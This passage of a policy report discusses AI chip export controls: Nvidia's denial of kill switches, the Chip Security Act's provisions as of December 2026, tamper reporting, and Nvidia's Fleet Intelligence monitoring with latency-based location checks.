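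Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors in a 5 August statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switch and should not have one, because a built-in control would create a single point of failure, give hackers and hostile states a target, and damage trust in American technology.

Reber accepted features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them. By that test, there is nothing wrong with an operator automatically revoking its own credentials. His argument applies to controls that the chip maker or a government holds over someone else's hardware.

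#### A single point of failure

If an intruder takes over one operator's identity service, the damage is mostly limited to that operator. A stolen key that could disable every GPU of a certain model would affect hospitals, banks and rival AI companies at once. The key's rightful holder could cause the same damage by mistake, as in the accidental mass shutdowns discussed earlier, but across many companies.

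The danger of a stolen signing key depends on how the shutdown works. If chips obey a signed "off" command, a thief with the key can shut them down. If chips need a signed licence to stay on, the thief can only issue extra licences, which defeats the enforcement but leaves honest owners' chips running. To shut those down, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences expired. Licensing is therefore safer against a stolen key, but it makes every owner dependent on the licensing service.

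Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 and planned to hold spare keys for. In 1994 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. His result supports scepticism about built-in controls because the people the control was supposed to bind could escape it, though most chip owners worry about such controls for a different reason. Smugglers would look for the same kind of flaw in a chip licence.

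#### Trust abroad

The H20 episode is some evidence that even a proposal can damage trust. The Chip Security Act had been proposed about two months before the Chinese regulator acted, and no law required tracking or a kill switch. But China also had a reason to favour its own chip makers, and Nvidia had sales to protect, so neither was a neutral judge of the risk.

China has since become less important to Nvidia's side of the argument. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company has told investors not to expect revenue from the country. The remaining question is whether buyers in places such as Malaysia or Europe would accept hardware that an American company or agency could turn off.

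#### The proponents' replies

Petrie and Aarne had made the absence of backdoors a design requirement four months before Reber's statement. Their system would be open source, and third parties could check that it worked as intended. A change to its rules would need approval from a set number of stakeholders named in advance. If a change needs $k$ of $n$ approvals, an attacker has to obtain $k$ keys, while any

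$$n - k + 1$$

holders can block it. With three of five, two stolen keys are not enough to change the rules, and two unwilling holders cannot prevent a change.

Requiring several key holders to approve a shutdown addresses the fear of a secret backdoor well and greatly reduces the danger from a single stolen key. It does not help a buyer who fears that the key holders will openly agree to disable its chips. That buyer would want enough allies among them to block the decision, which a government enforcing export controls is unlikely to grant.

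O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use carelessly designed mechanisms to infringe privacy and suppress legitimate activity, and they want limits on how third parties obtain and use the information. A lid sensor reading reveals little by itself, but much more when it is signed and includes the server's identity and location.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. A committee voted 42 to 0 in its favour on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, according to Eastland, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act was therefore likely to pass, but it was not yet law.

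Eastland's unnamed sources described only minimal changes to the bill and did not give the final wording. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a detailed version for the House's defence bill, dated 28 June. Its main provisions are as follows.

| Subject | Provision in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Main duty | Within a year, the Commerce Department must require exported AI chips and servers to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them |
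| Accepted mechanisms | On-site audits, periodic confirmation by a reliable company, location checks over the network, or other methods that Commerce approves |
| Tampering | Commerce may require a report to BIS when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion, including when there is evidence of tampering |
| Kill switch | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require one |
| Hardware | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require physical changes for location checks |
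| Scope | Data-centre GPUs and similar products, but not ordinary CPUs; nothing directs Commerce to apply the rules inside the United States |

On a plain reading, the kill-switch provision means only that the Act does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, which is not the same as a ban. The Act also lets Commerce add stronger mechanisms later, after assessing methods that include preventing unauthorised use. The first assessment is due within two years of the Act becoming law, and Commerce then has up to two more years to impose new requirements. A future administration could try to use that power to require a disabling mechanism, but Commerce must give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks, and an opponent could challenge the attempt.

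The Act would not require a tamper sensor, but one could count as a chip security mechanism because the definition includes physical mechanisms. If a company were allowed to provide periodic confirmation instead, it would have a reason to keep good repair records, because it would have to certify continuous control of the products and either do any repairs itself or directly supervise them.

#### Reporting a tamper event to the government

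Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, describe a requirement that chip makers notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The June text is weaker because it leaves Commerce to decide whether its rule includes such reports. Through such a report, BIS would learn of a tamper event but would gain no control over the server.

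The definition of "evidence of tampering" would matter a great deal in practice. Consider 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, and the earlier assumption that staff open 5 percent of servers each month. That gives

$$\frac{100{,}000}{8} \times 0.05 = 625$$

openings a month. If every opening counted, BIS would receive 625 reports a month from these servers alone. If only openings without a matching repair record counted, and 1 percent lacked one, it would receive about six, plus any from faulty sensors. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expected an earlier version of the bill to create work for ten additional employees, who would also write rules and process licences. They could investigate six reports a month properly but not 625. The June text does allow companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before reporting, which would help to remove false alarms.

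### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own requirement before Congress had finished. In November 2026, it began requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, to get official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, the company extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (firms that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States. Eastland confirms the extension, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* quotes chief executive Jensen Huang on the announcement and reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

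Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) lists the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing as still unknown.

#### How it works

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the two newest generations it supports, the service can also use attestation to check that components are genuine and correctly configured. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) lists the readings as power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay.

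Network delay can help to locate a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures the time $t$ until the signed answer arrives. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed is $c$, so the chip's distance $d$ must satisfy

$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}.$$

If a chip answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Such an answer to a challenge from Kuala Lumpur would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

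However, a computer left behind in Malaysia could use a stolen signing key to answer location checks for a GPU in China. Location checks therefore need protection against physical tampering, even though the Act and Nvidia's requirement focus on location.

#### Whether it can disable a GPU

The public descriptions still support Nvidia's account that Fleet Intelligence only monitors. Exame reports that when Nvidia presented the tool, it denied that its GPUs had a remote off-switch. After the November announcement, TecnoAndroid described a program that only reads data. None of the reports mentions a command that would stop a GPU.

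The lack of a kill switch is partly Nvidia's choice, however. Petrie and Aarne point out that firmware changes generally need the chip designer's help, so Nvidia is in the best position to add a licence check, though owners would have to install it. Even without that change, Nvidia gives official partners preferred access to its chips, so it could withhold future supplies from a firm that refused monitoring. That would take months to hurt the firm, and its existing servers would keep running.

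#### Whether it detects an opened server

No published description of Fleet Intelligence mentions a lid switch or an intrusion latch. Fleet Intelligence may still monitor physical intrusion, because "hardware status" is broad enough to include either one. To report that a server was opened while its power was off, it would also have to read a latch.

If Nvidia or Commerce added such a reading, a sensor that the operator had installed to protect its model would also be used to enforce export controls. The operator might accept that but keep control of the response, sending the signed tamper counter to Nvidia while reserving the power to revoke credentials for itself. A remote off-switch controlled by someone else is useful only when the sensor is meant to catch the server's owner. It would add little protection for a company guarding its own weights, because the company can already cut the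 server's power and refuse it keys.
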